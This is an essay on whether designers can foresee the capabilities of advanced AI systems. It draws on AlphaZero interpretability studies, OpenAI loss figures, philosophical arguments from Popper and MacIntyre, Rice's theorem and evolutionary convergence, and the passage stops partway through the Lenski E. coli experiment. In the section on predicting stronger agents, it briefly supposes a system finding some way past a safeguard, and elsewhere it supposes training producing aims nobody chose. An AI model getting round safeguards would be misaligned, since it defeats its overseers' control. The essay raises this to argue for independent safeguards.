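# Can designers foresee the capabilities that advanced AI systems will need or develop?

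## What would it mean to foresee a capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do things that otherwise take human thought, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or finding a flaw in a program. For much of the field's history, programmers wrote the rules their systems followed. Today's leading systems are built with machine learning. Engineers set up a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connection strengths, and run a procedure that adjusts those strengths until the network's outputs score well on some measure. The engineers choose the network, the measure and the training examples, but they do not program the abilities that result.

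A company has to decide what to test an AI system for, what safeguards to put around it and whom to give it to, and it has to make at least some of these decisions before the system exists. How much can designers work out beforehand about what a future system will be able to do and how it will do it? The answer depends a good deal on what counts as foreseeing a capability.

### Capabilities and the features behind them

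A capability is something a system can do when someone prompts or equips it well. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, gives a formal version. Take a model M, a range of questions Q, a range P of ways to phrase the prompt, and a score m for each answer. The capability is present if the average score

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,]$$

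stays significantly above a baseline τ and survives small rewordings of question and prompt. On this definition one lucky answer does not establish a capability, and one failure does not rule it out. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out of a model as it stands, from absent ones, which need further training. The usual word for bringing out what a model can already do is elicitation, and a tester who does it badly will report as absent something that is merely latent.

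Developers mostly measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures a capability only roughly, because it averages over very different items and a model can lose points when a question is ambiguous or the scoring program misreads its answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore identifies a capability by the pattern of performance that holds steady across groups of similar items, not by the benchmark's name.

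A cognitive feature is an internal function or structure that helps produce capabilities. Examples include memory, planning, and a world model, which is an internal representation of how an environment works that lets a system predict the effects of actions. Even in very small systems, a capability does not reliably show which features are present. For example, the fact that a system plays chess does not prove that it plans.

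The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 8 + 6 gives 2. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a small trained network that turns each number into a rotation around a circle and composes the two rotations. If the numbers wrap at P, the number a becomes a turn of 2πka/P for some whole number k. Adding the turns for a and b gives 2πk(a + b)/P, and since full circles drop out, the final angle encodes the wrapped sum. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks of similar structure, trained on the same task, often learn a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two numbers' points on the circle and computes the answer from the midpoint's position inside the circle. Changing a network's width, or the strength of the component that mixes information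 between inputs, could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

Later work complicates the contrast. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise finds that these networks share a map from internal representation to output, but it covers only modular addition, so it is weak evidence about large models. Both results seem compatible with the original finding. The networks have different circuits, but a more abstract description of what those circuits compute fits them all. A prediction about internals must therefore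 specify its level of detail before anyone can judge whether it came true.

The differences may matter in practice. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that networks often perform a function with several disconnected mechanisms when they could reuse one, and that these mechanisms become entangled with unrelated functions. The follow-up *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that representations that avoid both problems are rare among those that solve a given task. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, two systems with equal scores today could differ in how well they generalise or learn new tasks.

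### What a task needs and what training produces

Suppose someone asks whether a future AI system that can run a laboratory will plan ahead. One could argue that it will because nothing could run a laboratory without planning. This is a necessity claim, meaning a claim that no system can do X without feature Y. One could also argue from the training process that the particular data, objective and amount of computing power used will produce a network that plans.

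A single working system that has X but lacks Y refutes the claim that X requires Y. A prediction about a training process covers only that process, and a change of network or dataset can make it fail even if the necessity claim is true. If X does require Y and training produces X, the designer can infer from the system's behaviour alone that it has Y. Without a true necessity claim, the designer must predict the mechanism from the training process or wait and inspect the trained system.

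Computer chess shows how a claim about what an AI system needs can be wrong. The London laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero without any hand-written chess knowledge, and it beat the older chess programs. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, all earlier strong programs for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) relied on a search method called alpha-beta and on rules of thumb that programmers had written for each game. Before AlphaZero, a reasonable observer might have concluded from this that strong chess requires hand-written chess knowledge.

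### How a current model is made

In a simplified account by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, companies make the language models behind today's assistants by building a large computer, using it to train a predictor on a very large amount of data, and then applying further techniques to draw out what the predictor can do.

The prediction stage is called pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, adjusts the connection strengths slightly so that the right token would have scored higher, and moves on. The outcome is a base model, which only continues text. Its quality measure is the loss, or log-perplexity, on text that developers kept out of training:

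$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 options.

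Next, in post-training, developers train the base model further until it acts as an assistant or an agent. They use example conversations or reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Much of this training elicits abilities the base model already has. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki describes 2023 research on reasoning models as unlocking an ability pretrained models already had to form their own chains of thought (working written out before the answer). He concedes elsewhere that newer methods blur the line between the stages.

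Designers choose data, an objective and an amount of computing power, none of which is an ability. The objective rewards good guesses at the next token and contains nothing about algebra or software flaws. A network learns such things to the extent that they help it guess or that later training rewards them. Pachocki's figures, measured on OpenAI's internal code, show how loosely ability is connected to loss, the measure of prediction error. GPT-3.5 reached a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of chains of thought. A model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. He says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would arrive at those values, though whether emergent abilities appear without warning is disputed. Loss also doesn't reflect every gain in ability. Writing out a chain of thought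 makes a model far more capable without changing its loss. Outsiders cannot check the figures, which describe only one company's models, but Pachocki's statement carries weight because he has full access to the training runs.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, anticipated this situation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He wrote that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

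### The four parts of a forecast

Turing's sentence already treats behaviour and mechanism as separate objects of prediction. A full forecast of a capability would state four things:

- which ability will appear
- how strong it will be, on some stated test
- by when, as a date or as an amount of training
- through what internal mechanism

Most real forecasts specify only some of these parts. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss falls to roughly 0.68–0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. His forecast gives a "when" (in units of loss) and a vague "how strong", but no "which". It could justify a developer in slowing down or testing more widely at that point, but it does not help the developer decide which tests to write. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss or task performance to computing power, data or model size, are best suited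 to forecasting "how strong" and "when". Even naming a benchmark specifies "how strong" only for a limited time, since the tests in use for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4.

AlphaZero is a useful test of foresight because its designers controlled so much of it. They chose in advance the games it would learn to play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a system that received the rules of chess, shogi or Go, began with random moves, and learned by playing itself. A predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had already reached superhuman play in Go by the same method, so the designers had reason to hope for similar strength in the other games, and AlphaZero did defeat a world-champion program in each. It reached superhuman level within 24 hours of training, but the team measured that time and is not known to have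 forecast it.

AlphaZero's designers specified its outer mechanism. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and Monte Carlo tree search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. The designers did not specify any chess concepts for the network to use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) later reported many familiar concepts in the network, found with probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a concept such as king safety off the network's internal activity. For most of these concepts, the probes detected little until around 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. By about 128,000 steps, the relative values the network placed on the pieces had converged towards the conventional ones. So a chess player who had predicted that AlphaZero would come to represent material and king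 safety would have been right, at least as far as probes can show. Probes establish correlation but do not prove that the network relies on the concept.

The same study reports a result that nobody could have predicted from the design. McGrath and colleagues trained the system four times from different random starting points and examined its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening. Two runs put 89% and 86% of their preference on a pawn move, and the other two put 93% and 89% on a knight move, the Berlin defence. Many experts consider the two moves about equally good, so the task required neither preference, and the random starting point seems to have determined which one each network acquired. Most of the factors the researchers extracted from the network's later layers remained unexplained.

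Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went after the part that human vocabulary does not cover. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find candidates, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines its search had considered, and solved for the simplest direction along which the chosen line scored consistently higher. Most candidates were useless, so two filters followed:

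1. A concept had to be teachable. The team took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and checked whether it improved on unseen examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. It had to be new. The team kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

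Then they tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, who all held or had held world championship titles. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions without any verbal explanation, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
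|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least about 0.3 for whole-number changes with that split. The gain would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but by a smaller margin. A bigger worry is that no comparison group studied other difficult positions, so some of the improvement may come from players learning to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

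Even with those doubts, the study shows how little AlphaZero's design revealed about its chess. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. Strong players know each of these ideas, but the combination was unfamiliar, so a designer trying to forecast this part of the mechanism in 2017 would have had no term for it. Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions of such concepts may oversimplify them.

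## Is there a reason in principle why designers could not foresee them?

AlphaZero's designers had no term for the bishop manoeuvre that a grandmaster later missed, though they might have found one with more time or better tools. Several philosophers, mathematicians and writers on AI have defended a stronger claim, that some predictions are impossible however hard anyone works at them. Four of their arguments bear on AI. Each has some merit but rules out less than it may seem to at first.

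### Predicting knowledge that nobody has yet

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave the first argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history from laws or patterns. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps:

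1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails in its basic aim.

Step 2 applies to AI with little change. What AI systems can do depends on training methods, and new training methods are new scientific knowledge, so any limits on forecasting science also apply to forecasting AI capabilities. McDonough illustrates the danger with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted mass starvation from the resources and population trends of his day. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food.

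Popper's reason for step 2 is that, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an article on the site of a free-market institute, objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has any of it now, but the definition doesn't show that there will be any. Similarly, a professor who tells students that they won't know the answers to the questions they can't answer hasn't shown that the exam contains such questions.

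The objection seems right, but it only partly weakens the argument. The article accepts that earlier ages failed to anticipate an enormous amount of later knowledge and that this will probably continue. Step 2 then becomes a well-supported generalisation about science, which allows for exceptions and degrees. Popper found step 2 convincing but conceded that it was not a logical proof. McDonough notes that Popper also exempted limited predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Designers make a prediction of this kind when they say, "If we train this network on this data for this long, its loss will fall to about 0.8."

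Popper also claimed to have a strict proof about self-prediction. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the book, quotes his conclusion that no predictor, human or calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that tries to calculate its own next result finishes only once the result has arrived. The biologist John Maynard Smith called the point reasonable in a review of Popper's *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books. But the proof does not stop a designer from predicting an AI system, because the two are separate predictors. It does stop a laboratory from calculating its own future discoveries, which matters for systems several generations away because they will depend on those discoveries.

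The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes the problem more vivid in *After Virtue* (1981), with an example he takes from Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. The argument has two premises:

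- To predict an invention, one must say what it is.
- If the invention consists in working out a radically new concept, then saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

If so, nobody could predict such an invention before someone made it. MacIntyre restricts the claim to *radically* new concepts. He doesn't count the flying machine as one, because anybody who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas. He also excludes lucky prophecies, since his subject is prediction on rational grounds.

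The first premise looks weaker, because a thing can be specified in more than one way. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* applies the argument to general relativity, claiming that anyone who predicted the theory in 1901 would have needed to know Einstein's field equations to specify what was coming. However, astronomers in 1901 already knew that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory allowed. Without knowing the equations, one of them could have predicted that a future theory of gravity would account for the difference. The prediction would have been risky, since the cause might have turned out to be an unseen planet or dust near the Sun. But it would have specified the theory by what the theory would accomplish.

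Descriptions of capabilities are of this kind. "Can prove an open theorem" describes what a system accomplishes but not how it does so. The wheel argument is therefore a serious obstacle to forecasting a new internal mechanism, but a much smaller one to forecasting the ability it produces.

MacIntyre comes close to this reply when he discusses another source of unpredictability, the choices people have not yet made. He imagines a chess player who always makes the same endgame moves as his identical twin and who learns that his brother faced the same position yesterday. The player can predict "I will make the move my brother made" but not "I will move the knight", so whether he can predict his move depends on how it is described. Similarly, until AI developers have chosen the data and the objective for a system, they can't predict whatever depends on that choice. Once they have fixed the plan,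 this particular obstacle disappears.

### Predicting a more intelligent agent

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came across the second argument when he tried to write about a character of superhuman intelligence. An author can't work out what such a character would do without being that intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made the argument more precise with a chess example. If you could predict exactly which move a stronger player would choose in every position, you could play those moves yourself and would play as well as the stronger player. But the other player is stronger by assumption, so you can't predict their exact move in every position.

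Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, extends this from chess to decisions in general in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a related proof based on world models. It argues that an agent needs a good model of a complex environment to act well in it, and that a more intelligent agent has a better model. To predict what agent A will do, agent B has to capture A's model. If B is less intelligent, B would have to accurately reproduce a model that is more accurate than its own. The essay concludes that designers should expect to get steadily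 worse at predicting what future AI systems will be able to do.

Yudkowsky's chess argument is valid for exact prediction of every move, but not for partial prediction. A beginner can often see that a grandmaster will recapture a piece. Someone could even predict 95 of a grandmaster's moves in 100 and still be a much weaker player, because the whole difference in strength may lie in the other five. The argument also assumes that the predictor relies on personal skill and has to keep up with the game. Given a copy of a chess program and enough time, a person who knows nothing about chess could work out its next move by following its instructions with pencil and paper. Designers of an AI system have such a copy only after training ends.

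The version with world models is also weak because a less intelligent agent may have a worse model of the world overall and still have a good model of one matter, such as how a particular rival behaves. The essay considers the related possibility that B might gain an edge from a simpler or faster model, and answers that this is implausible in practice. That may well be so, but a proof by contradiction has to show that it is impossible. The final step, from actions to capabilities, is weaker still, because one can know what an agent can achieve without knowing which actions it will take.

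Chess ratings show how large that gap can be. Under the system devised by Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, a player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a 400-point advantage, the exponent is −1 and E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The formula gives 0.5 for equal players, about 0.76 for a 200-point advantage and 0.99 for 800 points. Put differently, the ratio E/(1 − E) equals 10^(d/400), so every 400 points multiply it by ten.

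A spectator who knows only the two ratings can therefore forecast the result quite well without being able to predict any of the moves. The forecast improves over a longer match. If we ignore draws and treat ten games as independent, the weaker player in the 400-point case has about one chance in a thousand of winning five or more. Yudkowsky himself stresses that the outcome can be nearly certain even when the moves are unknown.

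Ćirković and Walker (2021) argue in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* that the universe will become less predictable as more of it comes under intentional control, because intentionally controlled things are typically less predictable. This is plausible for the path an agent takes. But when the agent is competent and its goal is known, intentional control can make the end result easier to predict. In a chess game, for example, nobody could guess from physics alone where the pieces will stand after 40 moves, but a spectator can guess which player will be losing.

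The chess case has three advantages that a designer may lack: the program's goal is known, the scoring rule is settled, and the rating difference comes from games the players have already played. That difference is not available for a program that nobody has built. The formula turns a known difference in strength into an expected result, but a designer needs a measured trend to estimate how strong next year's program will be.

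*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reports that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein think people should trust expert intuition only when the cues an expert sees have a stable relationship to what follows, and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Forecasting the first appearance of an unfamiliar ability meets neither condition very well, whereas forecasting chess results meets both.

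Designers can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. Someone about to play a much stronger opponent knows that defeat is likely but does not know which weakness the opponent will exploit, and so cannot repair it beforehand. Likewise, a developer might be confident that a system will find some way past a safeguard without knowing which. That confidence would be a reason to add independent safeguards or limit access, but it would not help much with fixing the particular flaw.

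### No test that works for every program

The third argument is Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others lack it, no general procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has that property.

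To see the proof in one example, suppose somebody had a checker that could decide, for every program, whether that program ever prints a proof of Pythagoras's theorem.

1. Take any program M and any input x.
2. Write a new program N that first runs M on x, discards the result, and then prints a proof of Pythagoras's theorem.
3. If M eventually stops, N prints the proof. If M runs forever, N never gets to the second stage and prints nothing.
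4. So by applying the checker to N, one could find out whether M stops on x.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program and input. So the checker cannot exist.

Svozil (2007) uses the same kind of reasoning to derive limits on prediction in physics, showing that a perfect predictor would have to solve problems that no algorithm can solve.

It may still be possible to establish what a particular AI system can do, because the theorem rules out only a procedure that is always right, always finishes and covers every possible program. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" is still possible, and so is a correct proof about one particular program. Engineers can also write programs in restricted ways that make such proofs easier.

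MacIntyre overlooks this room for partial success when he uses a related result in *After Virtue*. He imagines a program that identifies some of the unproved mathematical statements that will be proved within ten years. He argues that such a program would contain a kind of decision procedure that the logician Alonzo Church had shown to be impossible. But Church's result only excludes a procedure that sorts every statement correctly, so a forecaster could still get some of them right. For example, a mathematician can reasonably bet that colleagues will soon prove a statement that they have nearly proved already. MacIntyre acknowledges that his premise is subject to some logical controversy, and he does not present his argument as a strict proof that the future is unpredictable.

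Today's language models are also much more limited than programs in general. A network of fixed size that reads a bounded prompt and writes a bounded answer always stops, so in principle a tester could run it on every possible prompt. In practice nobody can, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, and running them all would take too much computation. No theorem about undecidability is needed to explain this limit. The theorem comes closer to applying when developers let a model run indefinitely with external storage and tools that write and run new programs, because nobody has then limited the computation.

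Rice's theorem also does not apply directly to mechanisms. It covers only input-output behaviour, and programs with the same behaviour can still work differently inside, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. The theorem therefore does not settle whether it is easy or hard to tell if a network contains a planning component.

The theorem also assumes that the program is already available, but a designer trying to foresee capabilities is asking about a network that doesn't exist yet. The nearest thing to a program at that stage is the training procedure, together with the data and the random starting values. Developers stop training after a planned number of steps, so this computation ends too, and one could find out what it produces by running it.

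### Processes with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, introduced the term computational irreducibility in the 1980s. A process is irreducible if no method can find its result with substantially less effort than running it step by step.

Wolfram's standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which a simple rule determines each new row from the one above. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the previous row was black. If the first row has a single black cell, the rule draws Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black. A formula then gives the colour of any cell in the billionth row without computing the rows in between. Under Rule 30, which is only slightly more complicated, a cell turns black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not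 both. Wolfram found no comparable formula for Rule 30, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether a shortcut exists.

The argument applies to AI only if some computations have no shortcut and training a large network is one of them. Computer scientists have proved versions of the first claim for certain problems. The second is a conjecture, but it is plausible for the exact connection strengths, since each of the many small adjustments depends on all the earlier ones. Small differences at the start can also grow. Popper made this point about physics using a result of the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, and the London Review of Books review connects it to modern chaos theory. The AlphaZero runs that ended with opposite replies to the Ruy Lopez may be an example from machine learning.

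*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a practical version of the argument from Lawrence (2016). The computation needed for exact simulation grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so people use simplified models. The errors in these models accumulate until, beyond some horizon, the forecast is useless and more computing power helps little. *How Feasible* accepts that such limits exist but replies that nothing shows people are near them. The reply concerns how well an AI system could predict the world, but it applies equally well to designers trying to predict an AI system.

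A system's overall behavior can be predictable even when its details are irreducible. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following any molecule. Weather forecasters know that next July in London will be warmer than January, even though they can't tell whether it will rain on a given day. If the same holds for neural networks, scaling laws fitted to small ones could forecast a large one's overall performance without anyone learning which connections it will use. Researchers would have to test whether this works for a given ability, because it can't be settled from the definition of irreducibility.

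Irreducibility would at most prevent developers from knowing the result of training in advance. They could still keep the trained model inside the company, test it and take precautions before release. However, this testing would come too late to save the money spent on training or to prevent any danger that arises during training or internal use.

### Abilities that nobody has conceived

The reply that people can foresee levels and outcomes has held up fairly well so far. But it relies on having a name for the ability and a way to score it, so it is much less convincing for an ability that no one has thought of.

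The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that people can't even ask questions that go beyond the concepts they have. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes his example of the ancient Romans, who had never thought of electronic computers and so could not predict the effects computers would have on society. A Roman with an abacus might have made a coarse prediction, such as faster arithmetic, and computers do provide that. But the Roman could not have predicted that a machine would one day find a flaw in a program, because there were no programs. If future AI systems work in a setting full of new tools and institutions, some of their abilities will likewise involve things that do not exist yet, and today's vocabulary can't describe those abilities even coarsely.

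It is unclear how common such cases will be. Most abilities that developers now test, such as translation, mathematics and programming, are things people already did. Many surprises may be new combinations of known ideas, like AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre. MacIntyre's argument does not apply to these combinations because, in his terms, they are not radical innovations. They are hard to foresee because there are so many of them, since a thousand known ideas yield about 166 million different groups of three. This is a practical difficulty that better search could reduce.

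Research can also change the standards used to judge it at the start. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023) presents a version of this worry that Shaw (2022) attributes to the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. People decide which research is worth pursuing with the concepts they have, but the research may alter those concepts, so the right standard becomes available only afterwards. Similarly, a team that draws up capability tests chooses them using its current ideas about what matters, and the system under test may give the team reason to revise those ideas. The tests can still be useful, but passing all of them is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and somebody should also look for behaviour they don't cover.

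These arguments also don't support confidence that an ability will never appear. *Nicholas Rescher*, a page of quotations on Today in Science History, includes Rescher's remark that if nobody can predict in detail what future science will accomplish, nobody can predict in detail what it will not accomplish either. A design team's failure to imagine a dangerous ability partly reflects the team's own limits, so it doesn't show that the ability won't appear.

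In the Old Stone Age, "some new tool for transport" would have been close to worthless as a forecast, because a sledge, a raft or a better basket would have made it true, and nobody would have known what to do about it. A more useful forecast would have been "within ten years, one person will be able to move a load across flat ground that now takes four". This doesn't mention wheels either, but it could have turned out false, and a village that believed it might have started clearing wider paths. It is useful because it specifies an ability, a level and a date, leaving out only the fourth part of a full forecast, the mechanism.

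A coarse forecast also needs grounds. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a set. They already had the telephone, which carried sound over a distance, so pictures were a reasonable next step. By this standard, predicting that AI systems will soon do longer versions of their current tasks can count as foresight.

*Progression of the Inevitable* argues, more optimistically, that the path of technology is largely inevitable. It cites steady trends, technologies that appeared in a similar order on separate continents, and the fact that most inventions and discoveries were made independently by more than one person. If inventions depended mainly on individual genius, so much duplication would be surprising. The evidence supports some coarse foresight, but over a shorter range than "inevitable" implies. People who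 make the same invention at about the same time usually share recent knowledge that makes it possible, which a forecaster a century earlier would not have had. The similar order on separate continents is better evidence of long-range regularity, though historians recognised that order only after the technologies existed.

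## What does evolution tell us about the features intelligence needs?

Repeated inventions in evolution are more independent of one another than those in the history of technology. Crows and apes have evolved separately since their ancestors split about 320 million years ago. If both nonetheless developed memory for past events, planning and tool use, a designer might infer that an intelligent machine will need them too.

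Writers on AI also cite evolution as a design process without foresight. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, and it eventually produced humans, who can prove theorems. Some warn that training could likewise produce abilities and aims that nobody chose.

### Would the same features evolve again?

Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist, thought that most features would not evolve again if the history of life were rerun. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would reappear, even in a million replays, because he thought evolution was contingent, meaning that its outcomes depend on chains of earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

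Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould used "contingency" in two senses. Sometimes he meant that identical starting conditions can lead to different outcomes, and sometimes that an outcome depends causally on the history before it. The AlphaZero runs that settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez are an AI example of the first sense. An example of the second would be an early choice of data that changes what a network can later learn.

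The second kind requires mutations to interact, as *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains. Some mutations help only when an earlier one is already present. If every mutation had the same effect whatever other mutations an organism carried, later changes would not depend on earlier ones.

Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist, is Gould's best-known opponent. He stresses convergence, the repeated, independent evolution of the same solution. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (Conway Morris, 2010) gives examples even from bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms. Both evolved a rotary motor that drives a whip-like tail, as well as forms that tolerate extreme heat or salt. Conway Morris suggests that microbes on other planets may therefore be more predictable than people expect.

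Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, objects, however, that Conway Morris collected his cases of convergence informally and had no unbiased way of measuring how common it is. Blount describes a more systematic count by Geerat Vermeij, who examined 78 major innovations in the history of life and found that 55 of them (71%) had evolved more than once. The other 23 seem to have evolved once, but they are older on average, and extinction and gaps in the fossil record may have hidden other origins, so 71% could be too low. It could also be too high, because Blount thinks Vermeij was generous about what counts as independent, since distant relatives can inherit the same old genes and build similar structures from them.

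Even when evolution produces the same outcome repeatedly, its timing can be unpredictable. Blount reports a study of bryozoans, tiny sea animals that live in colonies. Some evolved a protective shield and, beneath it, a water-filled sac. Both structures required an earlier step, the evolution of a certain kind of spine. They first appeared 22 and 33 million years after the spines, yet each then evolved several times. A forecaster with the right theory could have predicted both structures but been wrong by tens of millions of years about when they would appear.

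How closely the lineages are related also matters. *Anolis* lizards on four Caribbean islands independently evolved much the same set of body types. Day geckos, a different genus, spread across Indian Ocean islands under similar conditions but evolved a noticeably different set. According to the 2018 review, close relatives generally tend to evolve the same solutions, and distant relatives do so less often. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, but woodpeckers use their beaks and tongues while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger. An AI system shares no ancestor with either, so if relatedness is what makes evolution repeatable, animals are a worse guide to the mechanisms of an AI system than to those of any living thing.

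### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould lamented that nobody could run his experiment, but the biologist Richard Lenski had started a small version of it in 1988, the year before *Wonderful Life* came out. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes twelve initially identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria live in a liquid that contains a little glucose, which they eat, and a lot of citrate, which they normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can later revive them.

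Shortly before generation 31,500, some cells in one population began to use citrate weakly. After generation 33,000, variants that used it better took over and the population grew several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had gained the ability after more than 65,000 generations.

Citrate use might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made the ability more likely to evolve. Blount and colleagues tested these explanations by reviving cells from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the explanation was one rare mutation, early and late cells should have been equally likely to gain the ability. The team found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples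 of the first 15,000 generations. Cells from later generations gained the ability significantly more often.

Finding no citrate users is informative because the number of cells was so large. If citrate users had arisen in the ancestor at a rate of one in 2.8 trillion cells, the team would have expected to see three and would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The ancestral rate was therefore probably below one in 2.8 trillion.

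Genome sequencing later revealed the immediate cause. *E. coli* already had a gene for carrying citrate into the cell, but the gene was silent in the presence of oxygen. A mutation copied a stretch of DNA next to itself, which put a copy of the gene under the control of a switch that works in oxygen. Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, summarise work that traces the earlier preparation to acetate, a waste product that some cells in the population had adapted to eat. This adaptation changed their metabolism so that taking in citrate became slightly helpful instead of harmful. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that the innovation depended on competition dying down. By then, mutations with large benefits had become rare, so a cell with a small new advantage could survive.

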